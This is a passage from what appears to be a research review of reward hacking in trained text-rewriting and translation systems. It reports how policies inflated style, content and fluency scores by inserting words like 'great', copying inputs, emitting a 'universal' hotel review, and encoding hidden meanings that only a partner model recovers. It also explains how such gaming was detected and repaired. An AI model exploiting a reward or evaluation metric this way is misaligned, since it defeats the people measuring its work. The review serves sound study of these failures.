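If hundreds of rewrites begin with a misplaced "great", the discriminator soon learns the pattern and the trick stops working. Perplexity is less sensitive to the misplaced word, because one odd word has a limited effect on an average over the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues found that the fluency reward alone was not enough. But the repaired model had both additions, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

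The discriminator adds a second model to train and a reward that keeps changing. It also measures only whether a sentence looks real, and "This game does the job I need it for!" looks like a real review even if the source never mentioned a game. The standard reward on Amazon also included the discriminator, but the noun swaps still appeared.

The repair for Amazon was to keep training the style classifier alongside the policy. Let $f(\cdot, s)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to style $s$. For a real sentence $x$ in style $s$ and its rewrite $y'$ into the target style $\bar{s}$, the classifier learns to maximise

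$$\log f(x,s) + \log\big(1-f(x,\bar{s})\big) + \log\big(1-f(y',\bar{s})\big)$$

The first two terms train the classifier on real sentences as usual. The last trains it to label the policy's rewrites as not in the target style. When the policy fills its "negative" rewrites with "game", the classifier is trained on hundreds of examples that contain the word but are not labelled negative, so adding the word no longer raises the style score.

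This limits overuse but does not teach the classifier what sentiment is. "Game" appears about 2.7 times per 100 real negative reviews. The gaming model used it 58 times per 100 outputs. The repaired model used it 5 times per 100, which is close to the real rate but still far more than human writers, who used it once. A word probably still earns the policy some reward as long as the policy uses it about as often as real reviews do.

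The last term in the formula also has a drawback, because it applies to every rewrite, including the good ones. Even if a policy correctly turned praise into criticism, its rewrites would still be added to the classifier's training data as "not negative". The repaired model's accuracy was 62.2%, below the 68.4% it had before reward training, though some of that earlier accuracy may also have come from product words. Updating the classifier also makes rewards from different stages of training hard to compare. Liu and colleagues kept the classifier fixed on some datasets and updated it on others, a choice that depends on someone noticing the problem. Work on larger models still uses rewards that change during training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, a method that trains the policy and its reward model together.

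### Why an accurate classifier can be a bad reward

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied how small flaws in a learned reward grow during training. They identified three causes: errors in the labels, accidental correlations in the data, and outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

One experiment on label errors used Sudoku puzzles, where a program can check every answer. A classifier learned to recognise valid grids from a million examples. Among the half-million labelled valid, 500 were invalid, and those were the only examples that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. A policy trained with the classifier's output as its reward soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Its average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were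 valid. A model that imitated the examples labelled valid, errors included, got 74.7% right.

To study accidental correlations, Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model on a reward learned from experts' markings of translation errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct, and by the end of training more than three-quarters of the translations contained one. Another run favoured the word "conduct", producing phrases such as "conduct the evidence", and a third overused "in accordance with". Banning a word would therefore probably not help for long, as Pang and colleagues expect that the policy would shift to other patterns, perhaps less noticeable ones. All these runs included a KL penalty.

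Outputs unlike the classifier's training data caused problems in a summarisation task. The classifier rewarded summaries for being faithful to their source articles, but its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens, which made them useless even though they could hardly contradict an article.

The noun swaps on Amazon clearly exploit an accidental correlation, but the Yelp trick is closer to the problem of unfamiliar outputs. "Great" does suggest a positive review, but reviewers rarely put it in front of a complaint, so the training data had few examples that would teach the classifier to give the rest of the sentence more weight.

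Pang and colleagues consider it effective to keep collecting human labels on the policy's latest outputs, so that the reward model trains on low-rated examples of new tricks. This resembles Liu and colleagues' updated classifier, except that people can label a good rewrite as good. The drawback is the cost of repeated annotation.

### Authorship embeddings

Newer systems often replace the two-way classifier with a model of authorship. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, used LUAR, a model that gives texts by the same author similar embeddings. For their system, ASTRAPOP, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B to rewrite Reddit posts in another user's style, with rewards for similarity to the target author and dissimilarity to the source author.

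In early experiments, training on these two rewards sometimes produced a model that wrote only empty or very short texts. This probably happened because very short texts contain little evidence of who wrote the original, so they score well on dissimilarity. A length penalty, added in response, takes about 0.28 off the reward of a rewrite half as long as its source and 0.65 off an empty one. The penalty addresses only this symptom and does not change the embedding.

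Their other task was to rewrite essays by learners of English as if the writer had a different native language. A classifier provided the reward. The essay collection balances topics across languages, which removes shortcuts like the word "game". The table compares the model before reward training with the best version after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that the reward classifier assigned to the target language and not the source | 30.0% | 66.2% |
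| Human judges who chose the target style over the source style | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| Embedding similarity to the source | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| Human rating of content, from 0 to 2 | 1.27 | 1.02 |

The classifier's score more than doubled, while people noticed almost no change in style and a clear loss of content. This looks like gaming, but the human evidence on style is weak. The judges had two options, so a random guess would be right half the time, and they may have been unable to recognise the styles. Liu, Agarwal and May give an example in which the trained model adopted the target's lower-case letters, spaces before commas and frequent typing errors, including "alot". These are real features of the target text, but a policy can also easily add them to any sentence.

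Authorship embeddings may also not measure what readers mean by style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited drafts from a language model until the text sounded like their own writing. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.244 between perceived similarity and LUAR's measure, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* used the same embedding model, trained to recognise authors, for both the reward and the evaluation. Its stories in Jane Austen's style averaged 0.984 out of 1, against 0.521 for GPT-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training. A score of 1 marks a level of similarity that only the closest quarter of genuine same-author pairs reach. The high average could come from excellent imitation or from exploiting the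 embedding model, and scores from that same model can't distinguish the two. The paper acknowledges that its measure may partly reflect shared words and subject matter, and that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated high-scoring patterns such as similar openings.

### Several classifiers at once

STEER, which rewrites text into any of 11 styles, is trained using the product of three scores, which come from a style classifier, a grammaticality classifier and an embedding-based measure of meaning. To check for gaming, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) rescored the outputs with models not used in training. STEER's combined score fell by 14%, from 34.3 to 29.4. The score of GPT-3 with ten examples in its prompt fell by 25%, from 14.7 to 11.0, even though GPT-3 had not been trained on these scores. The drop in STEER's score is therefore not evidence that it exploited quirks of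 the models used in training.

The check is much less likely to detect biases in the data, because the new style classifier had the same architecture and training data as the old one and differed only in its random starting point. On Amazon, even classifiers with different architectures had shared a bias.

Hallinan and colleagues did not ask people to rate style, because three language-processing experts who had seen 20 examples of each style identified only 40% of test sentences correctly. The classifier identified 84.5%, which makes it the better judge of sentences written by people. But this accuracy does not show that it can judge sentences optimised to raise its score, just as 99.3% accuracy did not show this for the Sudoku classifier.

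One of STEER's published examples rewrites "Can't sleep at all. Smh." as "I mean, I can't sleep at all." to match American English of the 1990s and 2000s. The edit resembles the Yelp trick of putting a typical phrase in front of a nearly unchanged sentence, but it could also be a reasonable rewrite. A reader can easily see when a sentiment rewrite still contains the complaint, but the line between using a style's markers and faking the style is much less clear when the target is a period or an author.

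Some rewards increase directly when a rewrite contains such markers. Gu and colleagues use a typical-vocabulary reward based on how often words occur at the target level and how distinctive they are. The formula exaggerates small differences, giving one level about seven times the weight of another if the rewrite's similarity to it is 0.02 higher. In a dataset like Amazon's, "game" could easily count as typical negative vocabulary. Gu and colleagues also report the sum of the style rewards as an evaluation result, and this sum would rise if the policy overused such words.

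### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can process the whole sentence and was trained on far more text than a Yelp classifier. GPT-4's style ratings of English sentiment rewrites agreed with people's ratings much better than a classifier's did, but the systems that produced those rewrites had not been trained against GPT-4. The experiments that do train systems against a judge mostly involve stories, general writing and mathematics, so they are indirect evidence about style transfer.

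*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) and *RLAR* (2026) show the same pattern with different exploits. *LongWriter-Zero* trained a model to write very long texts, using a reward model for writing quality as one of its rewards. The policy learned to use stock openings and sophisticated-sounding words that the reward model overrated, much as the Yelp policy used "great". In *RLAR*, models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than those of models trained partly on fixed rules.

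*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write stories, using the model's own checks of the text as the reward. The model's score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and some stories contained meaningless strings of symbols. In one story about a reporter, the phrase "had covered small-town oddities for" was followed by underscores, a plus sign and a hash. A different training method, which compared stories in pairs and made the criteria harder over time, reduced the repetition score to 7.5.

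The clearest measurements come from school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model judged whether each solution was right. The judge's scores climbed steeply while true accuracy peaked early, and the policy began adding excessive brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, as did a penalty on steep gradients. The gradient penalty gave better final accuracy and let a weaker judge match the results of a stronger judge used without the penalty. The judge in the main experiment had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would be unlikely to mistake HTML tags for a correct solution, but the longer outputs in *RLAR* came from training against GPT-5.

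## Gaming the content score

A policy can get a high content score by returning its input unchanged, which is easier than producing text that a style classifier mislabels. Pang and Gimpel compared rewrites of 1,000 Yelp sentences with human-written versions. The unchanged sources had a BLEU of 31.4 out of 100, although the classifier assigned only 2.4% of them to the target style. The best system in the comparison reached 22.5.

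Liu and colleagues also scored unchanged copies. Their Yelp figure is lower, probably because the BLEU settings differ, but copying still outscores every system on both Yelp and Amazon.

| Dataset | Copy: BLEU against human rewrites | Best system: BLEU against human rewrites | Human rewrites: BLEU against source | Lowest system: BLEU against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 22.5 | 20.7 | 22.5 | 29.1 |
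| Amazon | 40.0 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| GYAFC | 41.5 | 46.3 | 21.5 | 27.1 |

Copying the input scores well because people who rewrite a sentence keep many of its words. Suppose the input is "The food is disgusting" and the human rewrite is "The food is delicious". The unchanged input matches three of the four words in the human rewrite. "The food is wonderful", which is a good rewrite, also matches three, and "The meal was wonderful" matches only one. An edit raises the score only if it uses words from the human rewrite.

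Training usually has no reference rewrites, so the reward compares the output with the source. Every edit then lowers the score, whether or not the new style requires it. On all three datasets, the human rewrites overlap less with their sources than any system's outputs do (last two columns of the table), so a policy trained on this reward would lose points for writing as those people did.

### BLEU or embedding similarity as the reward

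Embedding similarity should be more tolerant than BLEU, since it can give credit for a different word with a related meaning. Liu and colleagues tested this on Yelp by training two versions of their model, one with embedding similarity to the source as its content reward and the other with BLEU.

| Yelp model | Style accuracy | BLEU against source | Similarity to source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
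| Before reward training | 91.7 | 51.2 | 76.2 | 392 |
| Similarity as reward | 94.2 | 52.6 | 81.6 | 292 |
| BLEU as reward | 91.3 | 59.4 | 81.8 | 315 |

With BLEU as the reward, the model kept more of the source's exact wording but scored almost the same on similarity, and fewer of its outputs had the right style. The three-point gap in style accuracy between the two models could partly be chance. Liu and colleagues also report unstable training and more outputs that began with an inserted "great", but they give no count of those outputs and no human ratings for the BLEU version.

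One of their examples makes the mechanism clear. The source is "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress."

| Output | BLEU against source | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|
| The source with "great" added at the front | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| The source with "best" in place of "first" | 64.8 | 81.9 |

The source has 12 tokens, counting the full stop. Putting "great" in front leaves all its token runs intact and adds one unmatched run of each length from one to four tokens. BLEU then combines the fractions 12/13, 11/12, 10/11 and 9/10, whose geometric mean is 0.912.

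Replacing the fourth word lowers the score much more, because that word belongs to two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. The fractions fall to 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, which gives 0.735. The published score is lower still, at 64.8, which matches a version that also has "is" in place of "was", so the printed sentence may contain a mistake.

Similarity between averaged word embeddings also favours adding a word over replacing one, although the gap is half as large. If all word embeddings had the same length and were unrelated to each other, adding a word to a 12-word sentence would give a similarity of $\sqrt{12/13}$, or 0.96, and replacing a word would give 11/12, or 0.92.

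With the weights in Liu and colleagues' reward, and before any adjustment for length, the second output would need nearly four times the style probability to make up for the gap. Using similarity as the content reward weakens the incentive to insert a word but doesn't eliminate it, since the model that gamed the Yelp classifier was trained with that reward.

### The length penalty in SIMILE

The full content reward, SIMILE, comes from machine translation. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, define it as

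$$\text{SIMILE}(r,h)=\text{LP}(r,h)^{0.25}\cdot\text{SIM}(r,h),\qquad \text{LP}(r,h)=\exp\!\left(1-\frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the output, $r$ is the text it should match, $|\cdot|$ is length, and SIM is the cosine similarity between averaged embeddings. The penalty is needed because repeating a text can leave its average embedding unchanged. For example, "The food is disgusting the food is disgusting" has the same average embedding as "The food is disgusting", so their similarity is 1.

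Wieting and colleagues found that when the reward measured only similarity, nothing stopped their model from learning to write long sentences with repeated words. When they penalised only outputs that were too long, the reward favoured short ones. The final version of the reward penalises any difference in length.

Liu and colleagues print the length ratio inverted, with the shorter length divided by the longer. Taken literally, their formula would reward a difference in length. It would multiply the similarity score of an output half as long as its source by 1.13, whereas the original formula multiplies it by 0.78. This is probably a printing error, because they describe the reward as the complete SIMILE model.

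SIMILE worked well in translation. On German to English, training with it raised BLEU from 27.5 to 28.6, while training on BLEU itself raised it only to 27.9. Human raters gave the models trained with SIMILE the highest scores for three of the four source languages. For Turkish, the exception, repetition remained a problem despite the penalty. Wieting and colleagues suspect that the reward works well only once a model is reasonably competent at translation.

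These results don't carry over directly to style transfer. Wieting and colleagues compared each output with a correct translation, so copying the foreign source would have scored poorly. In style transfer without references, the reward compares the output with the model's input, so copying the input would score well on content.

### Content that only another model can recover

A reconstruction reward measures how easily a backward model can recover the source from the rewrite, so it doesn't automatically penalise different wording. Copying still scores extremely well because an intact source is the easiest to recover. *Transductive Learning for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2021) notes that a model trained only on reconstruction objectives merely learns to copy its input. The model needs another objective, usually a style reward, to make it change the text.

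Reconstruction does help preserve content when it is combined with other objectives. When Pang and Gimpel added it to their base model, similarity on Yelp rose from 0.719 to 0.770 with almost no change in style accuracy. Human judges found that the new model preserved meaning better in 25.4% of comparisons and worse in 1.5%, with the rest tied. None of the other objectives Pang and Gimpel tested improved content preservation as much.

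Reconstruction is an imperfect test of whether a rewrite keeps the content, because a backward model can sometimes recover content that a reader can't see. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) showed this in a system that converts aerial photographs into maps and back. The system hid details of each photograph in the map as a nearly invisible pattern, and could then reconstruct the photograph almost regardless of what the map showed. Sentences have less room for hidden patterns than images do, but two models can still use words to encode meanings that a reader wouldn't recognise.

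The closest evidence from text comes from a translation game. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. The first model's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and it did not measure whether the intermediate text was still English.

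| Training | French to German, BLEU | French to English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Only the second model learns | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both models learn | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both learn, with a reward for probable English | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Both learn, with a further reward for matching a picture | 27.9 | 23.7 |

Letting the first model adapt raised the German score by about two points and lowered the English score by nearly 15. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the correct English had "child", and the German model correctly translated it as "kind". A language-model reward for probable English repaired much of the damage, but some outputs then read better while still losing part of the meaning. The picture reward helped because it tied the English to something outside the two models.

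Lee and colleagues' game differs from style transfer because the second model had to produce a German translation, not recover the original French, but the incentive is similar. A negative review might say "disgusting", "awful" or "terrible", and a reader usually can't tell from a natural positive rewrite which word the original used. A policy could make its source easier to recover by always turning "disgusting" into "delicious" and "awful" into "great". That code would be harmless, but writing "punk" for "child" would not be. A backward model that stays fixed during training leaves less room for such codes, because it can't learn new meanings for words.

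Reconstruction rewards are still used. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a single model translate a sentence into another language and back several times, then scores each returned sentence by how many short runs of characters and words it shares with the source. Using one model for both directions makes training simpler, but the two directions always change together.

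### Names, numbers and negation

Embedding similarity can also miss changes in meaning, even when a policy makes real edits. Averaging word embeddings gives each word similar influence, though a single word can decide what a sentence means. Adding "not" to a 20-word sentence, for example, barely changes the average. Averaging also ignores word order, so "the host thanked the guest" and "the guest thanked the host" have identical embeddings.

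More advanced measures have related problems. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that COMET, a neural-network translation measure, is insensitive to numbers and names.

Checks based on question answering try to test facts directly. QuestEval generates questions about a text and compares the answers based on the source with those based on the output. Suppose the task is to make the review "The food is disgusting" positive. A question about what is being reviewed could catch the wrong rewrite "The movie is great", but a question about what the food was like could penalise the correct rewrite "The food is delicious". Entailment models, which predict whether one sentence follows from another, have the same problem with sentiment, because the correct rewrite contradicts its source. Both approaches suit changes in formality better, because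 those should preserve both facts and opinions.

### Learned translation metrics as rewards

Liu and colleagues suggested that newer learned metrics might make better content rewards. Translation researchers have already trained models to score well on some of these metrics, including BLEURT. BLEURT compares an output with a reference, and its developers built it by fine-tuning the language model BERT to predict human ratings of translations.

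Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used BLEURT to improve models that translate into English. Their method generates ten candidate translations and makes the one with the highest BLEURT score more probable relative to the one with the lowest. For Japanese-to-English translation, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8.

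Human judges did not find the translations worse overall, even though a drop of eight points looks like gaming. Across three source languages, they preferred the BLEURT-trained model for coverage of the source's meaning in 23% of comparisons and the original model in 17%. The split was 24% to 22% on relevance of meaning, and the models tied on fluency. These differences are small given that each language had only 50 test sentences.

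Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse. BLEU can therefore fall because a translation uses better words that are not in the reference. But they also found that changing only a rare surname could change the BLEURT score a lot.

Yan and colleagues trained models to translate both into and out of English. Training on BLEURT was stable for translation into English, and other metrics mostly held up. But for English to German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to produce what they call a universal translation, an output that scores well against any reference.

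The universal translation was a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. The model produced it for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and the same text with one letter capitalised differently for another 386. BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that related data also made BLEURT score these sentences too highly. Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led instead to outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" up to about 20 times.

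Two changes prevented the collapse. The first combined BLEURT with a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore (which matches words by their embeddings). The hotel review no longer dominated the outputs, which were again as varied as human translations. The second mixed the reward with ordinary training on correct translations, a kind of data that style transfer usually lacks.

Translation scored without references is a closer parallel to style transfer, because the metric compares the output directly with its source. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mending the Holes* that such metrics give a perfect score to an output that just repeats the source. When they trained large language models on these metrics, the models learned to copy the source for some language pairs.

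Their examples show other flaws in MetricX, a leading metric that runs from −25 to 0. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −3.08 and a Korean translation scored −2.36. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes' concentration scored −2.05.

The repaired reward has three parts:

$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}+20\cdot F_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

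$F_1$ is high when most words in the source have a counterpart in the output and vice versa, so it penalises omissions and inventions. But the word matching works across languages, so it can't detect a translation into the wrong language, and the reward needs a separate language check. Words copied from the source also match perfectly, which encouraged outputs that mixed two languages. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues therefore remove the mixed-in segments before scoring.

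With the repaired reward, the average rating of one model's translations rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100, as scored by Gemini 3 Flash, a language model not used in the training reward. Much of the repair depends on the language check, because a program can identify most languages reliably and so reject a copy outright. Style transfer has no equally reliable check, because the style classifier that would have to reject the copy can itself be gamed.

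### Measuring content when the style should change

How closely a content metric matches human judgments depends heavily on the test sentences. Pauli and colleagues first tested metrics on the outputs of existing style-transfer systems, then built 500 test rewrites. For each source text, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a factual error.

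In one example, the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" had to be rewritten in a more positive tone. The faithful rewrite described the presidents strengthening important ties over lunch. The unfaithful one replaced the Brazilian president with the first lady, saying that the President of China "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". The table shows how closely each metric's scores correlated with human ratings of content.

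| Metric, comparing rewrite with source | Existing systems' outputs | Constructed test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood measure (8 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Pauli and colleagues suggest that similarity to the source seems like a good measure of content in existing systems' outputs because the successful rewrites also happen to be the closest to the source. They designed their own test to break that link, and on its 50 sentiment rewrites, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −0.82.

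The constructed test makes similarity metrics look worse than they are on ordinary outputs. It is more relevant to training, because optimisation also pushes a policy towards sentences that score well despite poor content. But people and GPT-4o-mini wrote the test's errors deliberately, and a policy might find subtler ones.

Llama 3 did best on the constructed test, probably because its prompt included the requested style. It did much worse on existing Yelp outputs, where its correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for BLEU and 0.53 for BERTScore. Mukherjee and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 was worse than embedding similarity at judging content in sentiment transfer. None of these results test whether a language-model judge remains reliable once a policy is trained to maximise its score.

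A simpler way to allow for the change of style is to mask style words before comparing the texts. Mir and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for Yelp reviews, where "disgusting" and "delicious" would both become blanks. Pang and Gimpel object that it fails on their other dataset, which pairs Dickens with modern fiction, because masking there also removes content words.

The likelihood measure in the table is Pauli and colleagues' own proposal. A language model reads the source with three different instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token of the rewrite, the measure takes the highest of the three probabilities:

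$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\,p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\,p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)$$

A token lowers the score only if it is improbable under all three instructions. In a positive rewrite of "The food is disgusting", "delicious" should therefore lower the score only a little, while "movie" should lower it a lot. But on the sentiment rewrites, the measure's correlation with human ratings was only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was much higher on the other styles.

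Even if this measure worked perfectly, it would give an unchanged copy close to the maximum score, because copying preserves the content. "Delicious! The food is disgusting" would probably score well too, because the first word is a likely start to a positive rewrite and the rest is a likely repetition of the original.

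## Fluency left out of the reward, and fluency scores that can be fooled

A rewrite can keep the original content, match the target style and still read badly. The reward in Luo and colleagues' DualRL system combines only a style score and a content score. A version trained on that reward alone could turn "We sit down and got some really slow and lazy service" into "We sit down and got some really great and great service".

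Neither score penalises this. The style classifier receives two strongly positive words and no negative ones. The backward model has to recover the source, and it receives nine of the source's eleven words unchanged. A natural alternative such as "really quick and friendly service" would leave the same two words to recover, so it would probably score little higher.

Luo and colleagues' full method adds standard likelihood training, which makes a given correct output more probable. The Yelp dataset has no correct outputs, so they create training pairs as they go. The backward model rewrites a real positive review as a negative one, and the forward model learns to produce the real review from that rewrite. The rewrite may be clumsy, but the target is always a sentence that a person wrote. These updates happen at every iteration at first, then gradually drop to about one in ten after 24,000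 iterations.

Three annotators rated the outputs from 1 to 5. A rewrite counted as successful if it scored 4 or 5 on style, content and fluency.

| Training on Yelp | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Likelihood only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Adding likelihood training to the rewards lowered style by 0.18 points and raised fluency by 0.58. Content also rose, even though the reward already measured it, so the artificial pairs probably taught the model the task as well as good English. Better fluency therefore can't explain the whole increase in successful rewrites. The results also don't show that reward training made a fluent model worse, because the model's first training pairs came from a simple template system whose outputs annotators scored only 3.42 for fluency.

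The idea of mixing rewards with likelihood training came from tasks with reference texts. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarise news articles. Their reward was a version of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. People then rated 100 summaries from each model on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
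|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries. One summary, about a Formula 1 race, ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." ROUGE-1 counts matching words whether or not they form sentences, and this summary scored 50.0 on it, against 44.0 for the mixed model's summary of the same article.

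The mixed model minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

The weight $\gamma$, which Paulus and colleagues set to 0.9984, also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, so its high value doesn't mean that likelihood training had little effect. Their models and DualRL were small recurrent networks without the general language training of current models, so they began reward training with less fluency.

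### Why an omitted quality can decline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a general argument about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the objective that a machine optimises includes only some of them. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
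- The attributes compete for a limited resource. Formally, a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and the machine eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value. Suppose fluency were omitted and still above its minimum. The machine could lower fluency slightly and use the freed share of the resource to raise style. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

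This result alone doesn't mean that the person ends up worse off, since the gains might outweigh the loss. A second theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level if two further conditions hold. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and the minimum value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. In an example about a content recommendation system, utility rises at first and later falls, so early improvement doesn't guarantee that the proxy is safe to optimise further.

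Text rewriting meets some of these assumptions. Readers value style, content and fluency, and an unreadable rewrite is useless however positive it sounds. But fluency doesn't always compete with the other two. "Really quick and friendly service" reads better than "really great and great service" without losing any style or content. Rewriting also changes whole words at a time, so the small exchanges used in the proof may not be possible.

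A weaker argument does not assume the shared resource. The best-scoring string of words overall must score at least as high as the best-scoring readable one. If some garbled string scores even slightly higher than every readable one, a strong enough optimiser will select it.

In practice, training stops long before that point. Fluency may also affect the reward indirectly, because the style classifier and the backward model learned from real sentences and may give lower rewards for garbled ones. DualRL trained on rewards alone scored 3.73 for fluency, whereas the theorem's final state would score 1. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the pressure better than its size.

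Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine can't affect the omitted attributes, the proxy can match the person's utility exactly, so any increase in the proxy also increases utility. No training method can hold fluency exactly constant, but freezing the model that writes the text comes close.

### Training only the prompt

Deng and colleagues also left fluency out of their reward, but they kept the text-generating model, GPT-2, frozen. They trained a small network to write a five-token prompt that makes GPT-2 produce the rewrite. A grammaticality classifier gave these rewrites a fluency score of 89.5. It gave 75.6 to rewrites from Liu and colleagues' model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned with two separate rewards for fluency.

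Deng and colleagues suggest that freezing the model may have preserved its fluency. Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' model kept more of the source, and Yelp reviews contain many mistakes. One test sentence begins "wendy 's has been know to be cheap", and a faithful rewrite could easily keep the error. Human raters also saw a much smaller difference in fluency than the classifier did.

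Training could change only the prompts, and the ones it produced were not fluent. One learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", and the average perplexity of such prompts was about 254,000. Gibberish in a prompt does little harm, because readers see only the rewrite. When Deng and colleagues allowed only fluent prompts, such as "I love my life (", perplexity fell to 82, but the content score of the rewrites dropped from 72.1 to 52.4.

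### What a low perplexity can mean

Perplexity is the usual way to add fluency to a reward, and it often agrees with human judgement. Pang and Gimpel asked people to rate the fluency of 150 rewrites from each of their two datasets. The rank correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.81 on Yelp and 0.67 on literature.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and text with little content is often predictable. "The food is great and the service is great" consists of common words in a familiar order. A review that mentions a restaurant "staffed primarily by teenagers" is harder to predict because it includes a specific detail. In Pang and Gimpel's literature experiments, the baseline model's rewrites had a perplexity of 22.3, while real literary sentences had 40.8 under the same language model. Of the eight models compared, the baseline had the lowest perplexity and preserved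 the least of the source's meaning.

Liu and colleagues report perplexity for several systems, along with human fluency ratings from 0 to 1 for 100 outputs of each.

| Dataset | System | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Tag&Gen | 312 | 0.87 |
| Amazon | Liu and colleagues' model | 205 | 0.87 |
| Amazon | B-GST | 197 | 0.89 |
| GYAFC | DualRL | 404 | 0.51 |
| GYAFC | Delete-and-retrieve | 226 | 0.40 |
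| GYAFC | Liu and colleagues' model | 145 | 0.70 |

On Amazon, a drop in perplexity from 312 to 205 made no difference to the human rating. On GYAFC, people found DualRL's output more fluent than the delete-and-retrieve system's, even though DualRL's perplexity was almost twice as high.

Perplexity also has no upper limit, so a few terrible sentences can dominate an average. If nine rewrites have a perplexity of 50 and one has 5,000, the mean is 545, which looks worse than ten mediocre rewrites at 200 each. Likewise, a reward based on the raw difference in perplexity would give 20 times as much credit for improving a hopeless sentence from 5,000 to 4,000 as for improving a passable one from 100 to 50.

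The fluency term in Pang and Gimpel's overall score, $\min(97-\text{PP},\ \text{PP}+37)$, deals with both problems. It peaks at 67 when perplexity (PP) is 30, and it can't fall below zero. The table shows its value for several kinds of text.

| Text | Perplexity | Fluency term |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictable text | 1 | 38.0 |
| Baseline model's literary rewrites | 22.3 | 59.3 |
| Real Yelp reviews | 27.4 | 64.4 |
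| Real literary sentences | 40.8 | 56.2 |
| Any text with a perplexity of 97 or more | 97+ | 0 |

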